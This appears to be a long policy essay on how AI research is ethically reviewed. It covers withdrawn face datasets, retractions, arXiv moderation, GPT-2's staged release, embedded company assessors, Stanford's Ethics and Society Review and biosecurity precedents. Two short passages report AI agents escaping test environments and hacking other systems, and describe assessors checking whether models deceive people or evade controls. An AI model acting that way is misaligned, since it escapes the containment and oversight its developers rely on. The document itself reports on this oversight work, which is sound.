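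The paper introducing the data passed peer review for a computer vision workshop in 2016. Harvey, an independent researcher, and the technologist Jules LaPlace then traced who was using the data. They found companies that supplied surveillance technology to the Chinese authorities, as well as work supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the verified citations, nearly half. Duke withdrew the data in 2019, five years after the filming, following Harvey's report and an investigation by the *Financial Times*. One of the data's creators admitted that the team had broken the IRB's rules.

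The same year, Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs taken from the web. The creators of Tiny Images, another widely used collection, withdrew it after the researchers Prabhu and Birhane pointed out offensive labels and a lack of consent.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled about a fifth of the papers citing Duke MTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, or datasets and models derived from them, and checked which had used the data.

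| | Duke MTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers read | 275 | 276 |
| Of these, papers that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, after removal | 73 | 54 |

Scaled up to all the citing papers, this suggests about 370 uses of the Duke data and 275 of Microsoft's in 2020 alone. Some authors had probably finished their experiments before the removal, so the 2020 figures do not show that every author ignored the removal. Later uses are harder to excuse. In *Statement for the Record*, Moreau (2026) has collected more than 3,000 papers from 2020 onwards that refer to the Duke data. He preliminarily estimates that three-quarters of them, or about 2,250, use it.

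Removal failed partly because copies survived under other names. Peng and colleagues could not find the original Duke videos online, but two derived datasets still contained images from them. They also found 20 public repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had earlier counted 135 papers using the Duke data, at least 116 of which used a derived version. These papers had passed review at leading conferences, including CVPR and AAAI. One derivative, Zhang, Ding and colleagues' *Occluded-DukeMTMC* (2024), received a new catalogue entry and a permanent identifier in December 2024.

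The owners also gave users little reason to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its data "because the research challenge is over". The Duke researcher's apology never appeared on an official page. When the two websites disappeared, so did the licences, including Microsoft's, which banned users from passing the data on.

Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, repeated this mistake in 2026. A critic had failed to convince it that a popular set of stroke images was "scientific nonsense". Kaggle removed the set only months later, when a journal complained about copyright, and left an error page with no explanation, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). A researcher who already has the images could not learn from that page what is wrong with them.

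Conferences can provide the missing warning by listing withdrawn datasets, as NeurIPS did in 2022. Peng and colleagues wanted conferences to go further and require authors to name their datasets, justify choosing them, and confirm that they had complied with the terms of use and checked whether the datasets had been retracted.

A list of datasets works only if it includes their derivatives. A reviewer who searches a paper for "DukeMTMC" will find Occluded-DukeMTMC, but not QMUL-SurvFace, a face recognition dataset that Harvey traced to the same footage. An author who downloads a ready-made face model may not know which photographs its developers trained it on. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of three datasets and believed they had missed others.

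Banning old benchmarks makes it harder to compare new methods with earlier ones, because researchers do this by testing both on the same data. The loss may be small for person re-identification. Wrobel (2026), in *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets*, found that training on such datasets did not improve tracking compared with a general-purpose model. A stronger objection is that researchers can't study the biases of systems trained on a withdrawn dataset if nobody can obtain it. Giving access only to vetted researchers would answer that objection, but somebody would have to run the vetting for years.

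Critics can also respond to dangers that did not exist when reviewers saw the work. In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset for testing whether two photographs show the same person. In 2010 the best reported accuracy on its easiest version was 84.5 per cent, too low for much practical use. By 2021 it was 99.9 per cent, and 41 of the 49 results added to the dataset's website after 2016 came from commercial systems. In 2019 the creators added a warning against using the dataset to judge commercial products, which the original reviewers could not reasonably have been expected to demand.

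### Retraction or a public note of concern

By retracting a paper, a journal tells readers not to rely on it and takes away some of the authors' credit. Retraction doesn't return anyone's blood sample or make others forget a method they have learned. Peng and colleagues point to several studies showing that researchers keep citing retracted papers, partly because many copies carry no retraction notice.

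Genetic databases do, however, remove records that come from retracted articles, which may give some protection to people whose DNA researchers took without valid consent. This works only for the papers that journals retract. The forensic database YHRD, based in Germany, contains about 132,000 profiles of men from across China, according to Moreau, while the retracted *Human Genetics* study covered fewer than 38,000.

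Editors sometimes have a more precise remedy than retraction. *Scientific Reports* kept a 2018 study of 1,842 people from four Chinese ethnic groups, but in 2022 its publisher removed the participants' data from the supplementary files because they had not consented to its release. Removing the data probably mattered more to the participants than whether the article was retracted.

A note of concern leaves the paper in place and warns readers about it. Journals can add one while they investigate, and some conferences publish a disputed paper with a note from the start, as SIGCOMM did with a censorship study in 2015. Other researchers can still learn from the mistake and check the results. But the authors keep a publication for their CVs, and a careless reader may conclude that the conference thought the method acceptable.

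How much readers can learn about the ethical objections to a paper depends on what the note covers. Wiley's note dealt only with a possible misrepresentation of data and a figure, so readers would not have learned from it that critics objected to sorting people by ethnicity. The IEEE S&P chairs published a three-page account of the Linux study that named the principles it broke and described a safer experiment. A future author would learn far more from that account than from the one-sentence explanation in the criminality paper's retraction.

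If the paper itself can still do harm, for instance because its files contain personal data, the journal should remove the harmful part without waiting for a verdict on the rest. If the harm is over, a detailed note informs readers as well as a retraction does. The remaining question is whether the authors should keep the credit, and Wu and Lu thought they should not.

### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

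These cases show that reviewers sometimes pass work with serious ethical problems, but not how often. People hear about a paper like the Linux study because reviewers failed to stop it. If reviewers had rejected it because the developers hadn't consented, hardly anyone outside the committee would know about it.

The number of scandals that reach the public does not show how often peer review fails, because it also depends on how many of the missed problems critics expose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 submissions have a serious problem. If reviewers stop 900 of them and critics expose 5 per cent of the rest, the public hears of five scandals. It also hears of five if reviewers stop only 500 and critics expose 1 per cent of the rest, even though reviewers then miss 50 per cent of the problems instead of 10 per cent.

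Whether critics expose a problem also depends on who it harms. Kernel developers and Reddit moderators could recognise what had happened to them and had large audiences. A Tibetan villager who gave blood to a police officer would have struggled to complain to *PLOS ONE*. The paper came under scrutiny because a professor in Belgium happened to examine it, and other groups may have no such advocate.

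The 30 retractions Moreau prompted can't fill the gap, because he chose which papers to question. They measure how publishers respond to complaints. His count of roughly 2,250 papers using the Duke data comes closer, since he is trying to find every use, but he cannot count the submissions that reviewers rejected for using it.

ICLR's public archive would allow a better estimate. Someone could search every submission since 2019 for the names of retired datasets and their known derivatives, then read the reviews to see how often anyone objected and whether the conference accepted the paper anyway. The estimate would cover only one kind of problem, which is among the easiest to notice, but it would include the cases reviewers caught.

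## AI research that no conference or journal reviews

A search of ICLR's archive would miss every project whose authors never submitted a paper. Some authors only post a preprint. Companies also describe their research in their own reports, build it into products or keep it private. Even when authors do submit a paper, rejection usually denies them credit but doesn't stop anyone from reading the work.

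Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects carry a serious risk. Companies keep 40 of them private or turn them straight into products, and another 20 appear only as preprints. The remaining 40 go to a conference, but 30 of those are already online. If reviewers caught every problem and rejected all 40 papers, they would deny 40 teams credit for a conference paper, but they would keep only ten papers from readers, and only until the teams posted them online.

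### Preprints usually come first

AI researchers usually post a preprint before the conference decides on the paper. OpenAI put its GPT-3 paper online in May 2020 and began offering the model to outside developers in June, but NeurIPS didn't announce its decisions until September. If the reviewers had rejected the paper on ethical grounds, OpenAI would have lost a publication, but people could still have read the paper and developers could still have used the model. ICLR also publishes the submissions it rejects.

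Preprints also weaken conditional acceptance. Authors who remove a harmful passage to satisfy a conference can leave it in the preprint. Even if they post a corrected version, arXiv keeps the old one available.

### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv, where most AI preprints appear, is growing quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These figures include physics, mathematics and other subjects, but AI has grown much faster than the rest. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

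Before arXiv posts a paper, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that it is in the right category, properly prepared and of interest to researchers. They can refuse plagiarised or falsified work and grossly offensive images. arXiv's published criteria do not mention missing consent, underpaid annotators or possible misuse. The criteria are not exhaustive, so a moderator could probably stop a plainly dangerous paper, but moderators are not required to look for such papers. They also don't give authors feedback, so they can't ask for a better account of how a team got its data.

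This fits arXiv's stated mission "to share research papers and facilitate scientific discovery quickly and freely", quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026). An ethics check would also need people arXiv doesn't have. If only 1 per cent of September's submissions had needed an ethics review, arXiv would have had about 400 papers to review that month. ICML's 56 ethics reviewers could have handled about 280 for the whole 2026 conference.

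On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, to reduce the large number of weak papers it receives, many written with AI. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

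The limit does little to stop harmful research, because a team with one dangerous paper needs only one submission. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time the moderators have. Adding an ethics check would make that problem worse.

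arXiv does make one kind of paper wait for peer review. In computer science, it takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, though The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers are unaffected. For these two kinds, rejection does keep a paper off arXiv. But they summarise or argue about existing work and seldom contain a new method that someone could misuse. arXiv could extend the rule to riskier research, such as new face datasets, but authors could still post their papers on their own websites.

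### GPT-2 and the developer's own decision

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a paper on its own website along with the smallest version of the model, then released larger ones in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) |
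| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

No journal or conference asked for the staged release, which the Partnership on AI later described as a pilot of responsible publication. OpenAI could publish the findings while holding back the model, a kind of control that conference reviewers lack. Staged release also eased the Collingridge dilemma a little, because OpenAI could watch how people used a small version before deciding whether to release a larger one.

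In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Withholding a model delays others only until they can rebuild it. That delay may be longer for today's largest models, which cost far more to train.

The other weakness of a staged release is that the developer reviews its own decision. OpenAI explained its reasons in public, but a company that decides against a staged release doesn't have to explain anything. The Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that companies rarely published the details of their internal reviews, so outsiders often couldn't tell how much, or at what stage, those reviews considered effects on society.

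### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies have become more guarded about their research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Outsiders can't count the projects a company never mentions, so they don't know what share of its research reaches a reviewer.

Some safety research also stays private. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

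When companies publish reports on their own models, they also choose the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A peer reviewer who had only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

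### Assessors inside the companies

METR saw the private report because Anthropic let it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside assessors examine unpublished work. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, in November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

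| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| May see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and transcripts |
| May publish | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto | Two reports | A report on released models only |
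| Company may remove | Sensitive material in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

None of these terms lets an assessor stop a project or block a release. Assessors can influence a company only through what they publish or tell its leaders. Transluce, for example, will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

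Of OpenAI's other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within the limits of its agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the programme as a whole.

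Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without advance clearance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

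METR has already published one assessment under Anthropic's redaction rules, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the set categories in its October announcement. METR could still tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

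These assessors can examine models and records directly, whereas a conference reviewer has only the authors' account. They can also begin before the work is finished. But the company chooses them and decides what they see, while conference authors don't choose their reviewers. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which helps keep it independent, but OpenAI still has to approve its staff and any request for more access.

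The assessors also look for different problems. OpenAI's four assessors will mostly study whether models deceive people or evade controls, and whether the company would notice. None of the announced tasks covers whether people agreed to the use of their data or what annotators earned. If the mood-reading team worked for OpenAI and never wrote a paper, an assessor could complete all its tasks without asking about the call-centre workers.

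### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission can examine AI models whose developers submit nothing for review, and it can impose penalties that no conference can match. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

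It is less clear how far these powers extend to research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could keep a finished model off the European market but would have little say over the experiments that produced it. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

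### Influence through careers and norms

Defenders of conference review can reply that rejection still matters because publication brings jobs and prestige, including to many people who later work at companies. The large number of preprints may even make acceptance more valuable, since nobody can read 40,000 papers a month and researchers need some way to choose. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviewers "have so much power shaping what stories get seen".

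Conferences can also influence papers before any reviewer reads them. The preprint of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper discussed the model's broader impacts in the same year that NeurIPS first required authors to include such a discussion. The requirement may have prompted it, though OpenAI had raised similar worries about GPT-2 a year earlier without being required to.

Researchers sometimes enforce a norm on publishers. In June 2020 a large group wrote to Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said that Springer would publish it. This was a different paper from the one that the *Journal of Big Data* retracted. According to the Partnership on AI, the group asked all publishers to refuse such studies. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper for a conference and had rejected it. So publishers do care about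 their reputation among researchers, but a company can sell the same technology to the police without publishing a paper.

Habits learned at conferences also may not last. The computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed seldom considered unintended consequences unless someone required them to. A researcher who moves to a company that seldom publishes will face the conference's questions less often. If the company holds a paper back for six months, its customers may already be using the method by the time a reviewer asks about the risks.

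## Checks before and alongside paper review

A funder or university can ask about a project's risks while the team can still choose another dataset, ask people for consent or drop the idea. Conferences and journals review the work after those choices have been made, but some have brought in specialists or required every author to discuss ethics.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Since 2020, Stanford University has made some of its AI grants conditional on an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The idea came from a rejected grant application. In a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences Q&A, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalled an email about the application in which his colleague Debra Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects, not to human society.

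In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how the review works. Researchers who want a grant from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attach a statement of about a page describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The statement then sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design follows them. Stanford added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

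HAI first chooses which projects it wants to fund, based on scientific merit, and sends only those to the ESR. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one from another discipline. The panel has included anthropologists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists. Each panellist scores the level of concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. HAI makes the final decision, but releases no money until the ESR has finished.

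### A tutoring system goes through the panel

In one of the larger proposals, six academics in computer science, education and psychology planned to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they promised to build tools that would multiply what teachers could do, and to fully automate teaching only where no human was available.

The panel asked what in the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them, and whose data the system would learn from. Its last, more technical question was whether a tutor trained to keep students engaged for as long as possible might do best by concentrating on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting the poorer students who drop out most often.

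The researchers cited evidence that teachers are among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI, and committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher. A specialist in education for marginalised groups would lead the data collection, and the team would test the system on a range of students. On the last point, they said the research aimed partly to find an answer, and promised to consult experts on educational equity. The panel then recommended the grant.

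Such an early review is limited because the panel approved only a set of promises. A school that later buys the tutor can still leave students alone with it.

Another case is closer to the mood-reading model for call centres. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering proposed sensing people's stress at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments might misuse the technology. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The researchers mostly described how they would protect the data they collected, and said little about what an employer might do with a commercial version. In the end they agreed only to explain the importance of their privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted that.

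### How many projects changed

In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the ESR had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Among those the panel had asked to respond, 67 per cent reported an influence. This small gap suggests that much of the influence came from writing the statement and reading the comments.

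The effect looked more modest in the interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One of them reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have mattered, but the team had already collected its data, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

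Stanford's four out of 16 is 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of resubmitted ICLR papers in which authors changed their methods or procedures. The two figures are not really comparable, because Stanford's relies on self-reports, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared papers. Some of the Stanford researchers had also applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and nobody measured what similar teams did without one. The people who designed the ESR also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

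In 26 of the 35 small projects, or 74 per cent, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned, whereas NeurIPS reviewers flagged about 5 per cent of submissions in their busiest year. Much of that difference arises because Stanford's panellists had to comment on every proposal and could raise minor risks, while conference reviewers flag a paper only if it may need further action. Still, people evidently find more to say about harm when they have to answer an open question about it than when they may leave a box blank.

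The panel was better at finding problems than at solving them. Its members suggested specific remedies for only a handful of projects. Several researchers complained that they couldn't tell how serious a concern was, or whether the benefits outweighed it. One found the exchange "a little bit like busy work". Bernstein and colleagues noticed that panellists tended to act like reviewers rather than coaches, and at least one panellist wanted to veto several projects.

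### The ESR since its first year

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and loss of privacy in 45 per cent.

In one of these projects, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Conference reviewers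 have only a few weeks and one comment box, so they could not have started a process like this.

The ESR is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* set a deadline of August 18, 2026 for the one-page statement, with awards to follow in November, and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. HAI expected to give about 25 grants of up to $75,000. The size of the grants limits the panel's power, because a team that would have to spend more than $75,000 to meet the panel's demands would do better to refuse the grant and find the money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues treat this freedom as a protection for academic inquiry, and it is, but it also lets teams avoid the review.

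The main drawback is the time it takes panellists. The first 41 proposals had two readers each, so they needed at least 82 reviews, or five or six from each of the panel's roughly 15 members. Giving every paper submitted to ICML in 2026 the same attention would take nearly 9,000 panellists. Reviewing grants instead would take fewer, because a grant often leads to several papers, and Bernstein and colleagues thought staff could screen out about half the proposals before any academic read them. That would still leave far more work than ICML's 56 ethics reviewers could do.

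Larger funders could spread the cost of ethics review. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme screened every proposal it was considering for funding. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and two or more outside experts then examined the proposals that needed a full screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks applicants about their work's broader impacts, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders frame such questions in terms of public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF add a question about harm to its form and one or two suitable reviewers to its panels, which would be cheaper than setting up a separate review.

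### Ethics committees at security conferences

Computer security researchers often attack real systems or study stolen data, so their conferences faced ethical questions early. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly because of the controversy over the Linux kernel study, and NDSS, a third leading conference, later did the same. The fourth, CCS, leaves ethical questions to the senior reviewers who run each subject track.

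Committee chairs described the usual process to Hantke and colleagues. A technical reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission system. The committee then advises the program chairs but has no formal power to reject a paper. The program chairs can also publish a paper with a note about the ethical dispute.

This process is close to the one at NeurIPS and has the same gap, because the committee depends on technical reviewers to flag ethical problems. The main difference is the committee's membership. The first committee at USENIX Security consisted of 15 experienced security researchers, who knew the field's methods well but shared its habits. In 2025 the conference added philosophers and paired them with technical members, and two of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said this worked well. Adding outside experts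 was also among the most popular reforms the interviewees considered, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. However, the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility, so the rating doesn't show whether a conference could find enough philosophers.

A single committee for all four conferences scored 4.0. One interviewee had seen one of the conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A shared committee would prevent that, but it would need funding, and the conferences have separate managements and tight timetables. Some interviewees preferred a joint body that set the principles and left decisions on individual papers to each conference.

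### Two years of compulsory ethics sections

In 2025 USENIX Security went further than any AI conference by requiring every submission to discuss ethics and asking reviewers to evaluate the ethics of each one. Authors got an extra page so they did not have to cut an experiment to make room. In principle, this closes the gap left by optional flags, because a reviewer who ignores ethics has not completed the review.

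The conference enforced the rule strictly. It rejected 350 of that year's 2,385 submissions for breaking its submission policies, 245 in the first of two rounds and 105 in the second. The first-round rejections were over 20 per cent of that round's papers, so the second-round rejections must have been about 9 per cent or less. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but the totals also cover other breaches and do not measure whether the research improved.

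More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought about ethics more than for any other conference, and now uses those thoughts to start new papers. But two junior researchers admitted copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. A program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the rule, mainly because of the automatic rejections.

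For its 2026 conference, USENIX required authors to include a separate appendix of up to one page, analysing the effects on everyone with a stake in the research or justifying another approach. In its call for the 2027 conference, USENIX (2026) announced that the appendix was "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". NeurIPS had also dropped its requirement for an impact statement after one year, and most of its authors then stopped writing one. Security authors may behave differently, since many now have a section they can adapt, but the 2027 papers will be the first evidence of whether they do.

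Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory section, with exemptions for authors who can answer four short questions: whom the work affects, how, what the authors did to reduce the harm, and why they decided to go ahead. This would spare theorists from inventing concerns. It would also let careless authors claim exemptions, so the conference would have to check some of these claims.

In its guidelines for the 2025 conference, USENIX calls it unethical to foresee that an activity may do harm, do it anyway, and then write about how others could avoid the harm. At most AI conferences, an author can satisfy a reviewer by adding a paragraph like that. USENIX also tells authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research. It encourages them to consider ethics as early as possible, but has no way to find out whether they did.

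### Advice before the study begins

Researchers could avoid many of these problems if they had someone to ask while planning a study. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to consult an ethics committee at that stage, but at least four senior researchers thought the committees had too little time.

Two senior interviewees remembered a similar effort in the security field, a service that answered researchers' questions about the ethics of their papers. It closed because few people used it, partly, they said, because the authors most in need of advice often don't realise that their work raises an ethical question. A voluntary service therefore mostly helps people who are already careful. Stanford avoided this problem by making its review a condition of the grant.

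Conferences could also require authors to submit their plans for an early ethics review before they may submit the full paper, as Nishi and colleagues propose. Reviewers would examine the data collection and experimental design while the authors could still change them. Hantke and colleagues mention two related proposals from 2024. In one, security researchers would register their studies in advance, as medical researchers do. In the other, a new federation of review boards would examine studies at an early stage.

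Reviewing a plan for every conference paper early on would take a lot of time. If ICML had spent ten minutes on a plan for each of its 24,661 submissions in 2026, the screening alone would have taken about 4,100 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Authors would also file plans for studies they never finished. AI researchers often change direction when an experiment fails, so the final paper may differ greatly from the reviewed plan.

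Conferences could limit the requirement to projects that collect data about people, deceive participants or test live systems. These are the cases where reviewing the plan can protect someone, and researchers usually know in advance if their project is one of them. A team that planned to record call-centre workers would have to explain how it would get their consent. A team that received recordings from an employer should also have to explain how the workers consented, because the rule would otherwise miss cases where nobody asked them.

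### How biology journals handle dangerous results

An early review of consent would do little about results that are dangerous in themselves. Biologists have dealt with such results for longer than AI researchers have. In February 2003, a group of journal editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should reject it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, which is hard to reconcile with removing the dangerous part.

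Under journals' biosecurity policies, an editor who worries about a manuscript asks biosecurity specialists to read it. Journals have flagged very few papers and rejected hardly any. That may mean dangerous papers are rare, editors are lenient, or biologists keep their most worrying results to themselves.

The hardest test came in 2011, when two groups submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. The virus seldom infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Each group had produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

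In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to compel them. Supporters of the recommendation feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release such a virus. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Both sides could have accepted a system for giving the details only to people who needed them, but none existed and nobody could build one quickly.

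In January 2012 flu researchers paused this line of work, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board read revised versions, in which the authors explained more clearly how dangerous the viruses were. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

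The specialists reversed their advice in just over three months. They had also entered the debate only after both groups had made the viruses and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The US government responded in March 2012 by telling its funding agencies to look for such risks in the projects they supported, using a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

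### What carries over to AI

The board could ask the H5N1 authors to remove particular mutations and methods. An AI paper on a better way to train models has no separate dangerous passage to remove, because the useful part is also the dangerous part. The closest equivalent is withholding code or a trained model, which works only until someone else builds a replacement, as two students did with GPT-2.

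Biology journals also had time to consider the two flu papers, which they held for months while governments and scientists argued. ICML decides on all its papers in about three months, and many are online before review starts. Biosecurity specialists also had a fairly specific danger to assess and could draw on decades of research on how viruses spread. Nobody has comparable evidence on how a new language model method will affect, say, fraud in five years.

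The lists suit AI research better than the screening does. A funder can check a proposal against a list of 15 agents in minutes, without having to foresee the distant future. AI conferences could draw up a similar list of subjects that always need a specialist, such as predicting people's ethnicity from their faces or designing toxic chemicals. That list would have covered Stanford's toxicity project. It would miss new dangers and need regular updating, but it would save ethics reviewers from reading thousands of papers on training models faster.

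Some AI research is also subject to biology's rules. A team that uses a model to design a virus has to satisfy the people who oversee the laboratory if it makes the virus there, but it may not have to satisfy anyone if it publishes only the model.

### Giving university boards a wider remit

Universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs) that can stop a study before it starts, so the simplest reform might be to let them consider harm to society. In the United States, the government would first have to drop the federal rule against boards considering the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study.

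The rule has a sensible purpose. It gives possible effects on public policy as an example, so a board can't block a study of, say, welfare payments because it fears what politicians will do with the results. But the rule also protects research on a face recognition system that police may use against a minority. PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, argues in its article *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research* that it may be time to revisit the framework because of AI.

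Besides dropping the rule, the government would have to change which projects IRBs review, because most AI projects never go before one.

Lack of expertise is another obstacle. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier research in which boards turned away studies of software flaws or lacked the knowledge to assess them. USENIX warns authors that a board's approval does not necessarily mean a security paper is ethical. A board that struggles to assess a study of software flaws is unlikely to predict how employers will use a model that infers people's moods five years from now.

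The greatest danger in letting IRBs forbid a study because of its possible effects on society is that they might suppress unpopular questions. The uneven decisions in the experiment on studies of discrimination suggest that some would. A researcher can turn down a Stanford grant or send a paper to another conference, but can't choose another IRB without changing universities. Bernstein and colleagues found that most researchers would let the ESR reject a proposal in an extreme case. The doubters, mostly engineers, wanted a very high bar for rejection, and one argued that a worrying outcome can be a reason to study a subject more closely.

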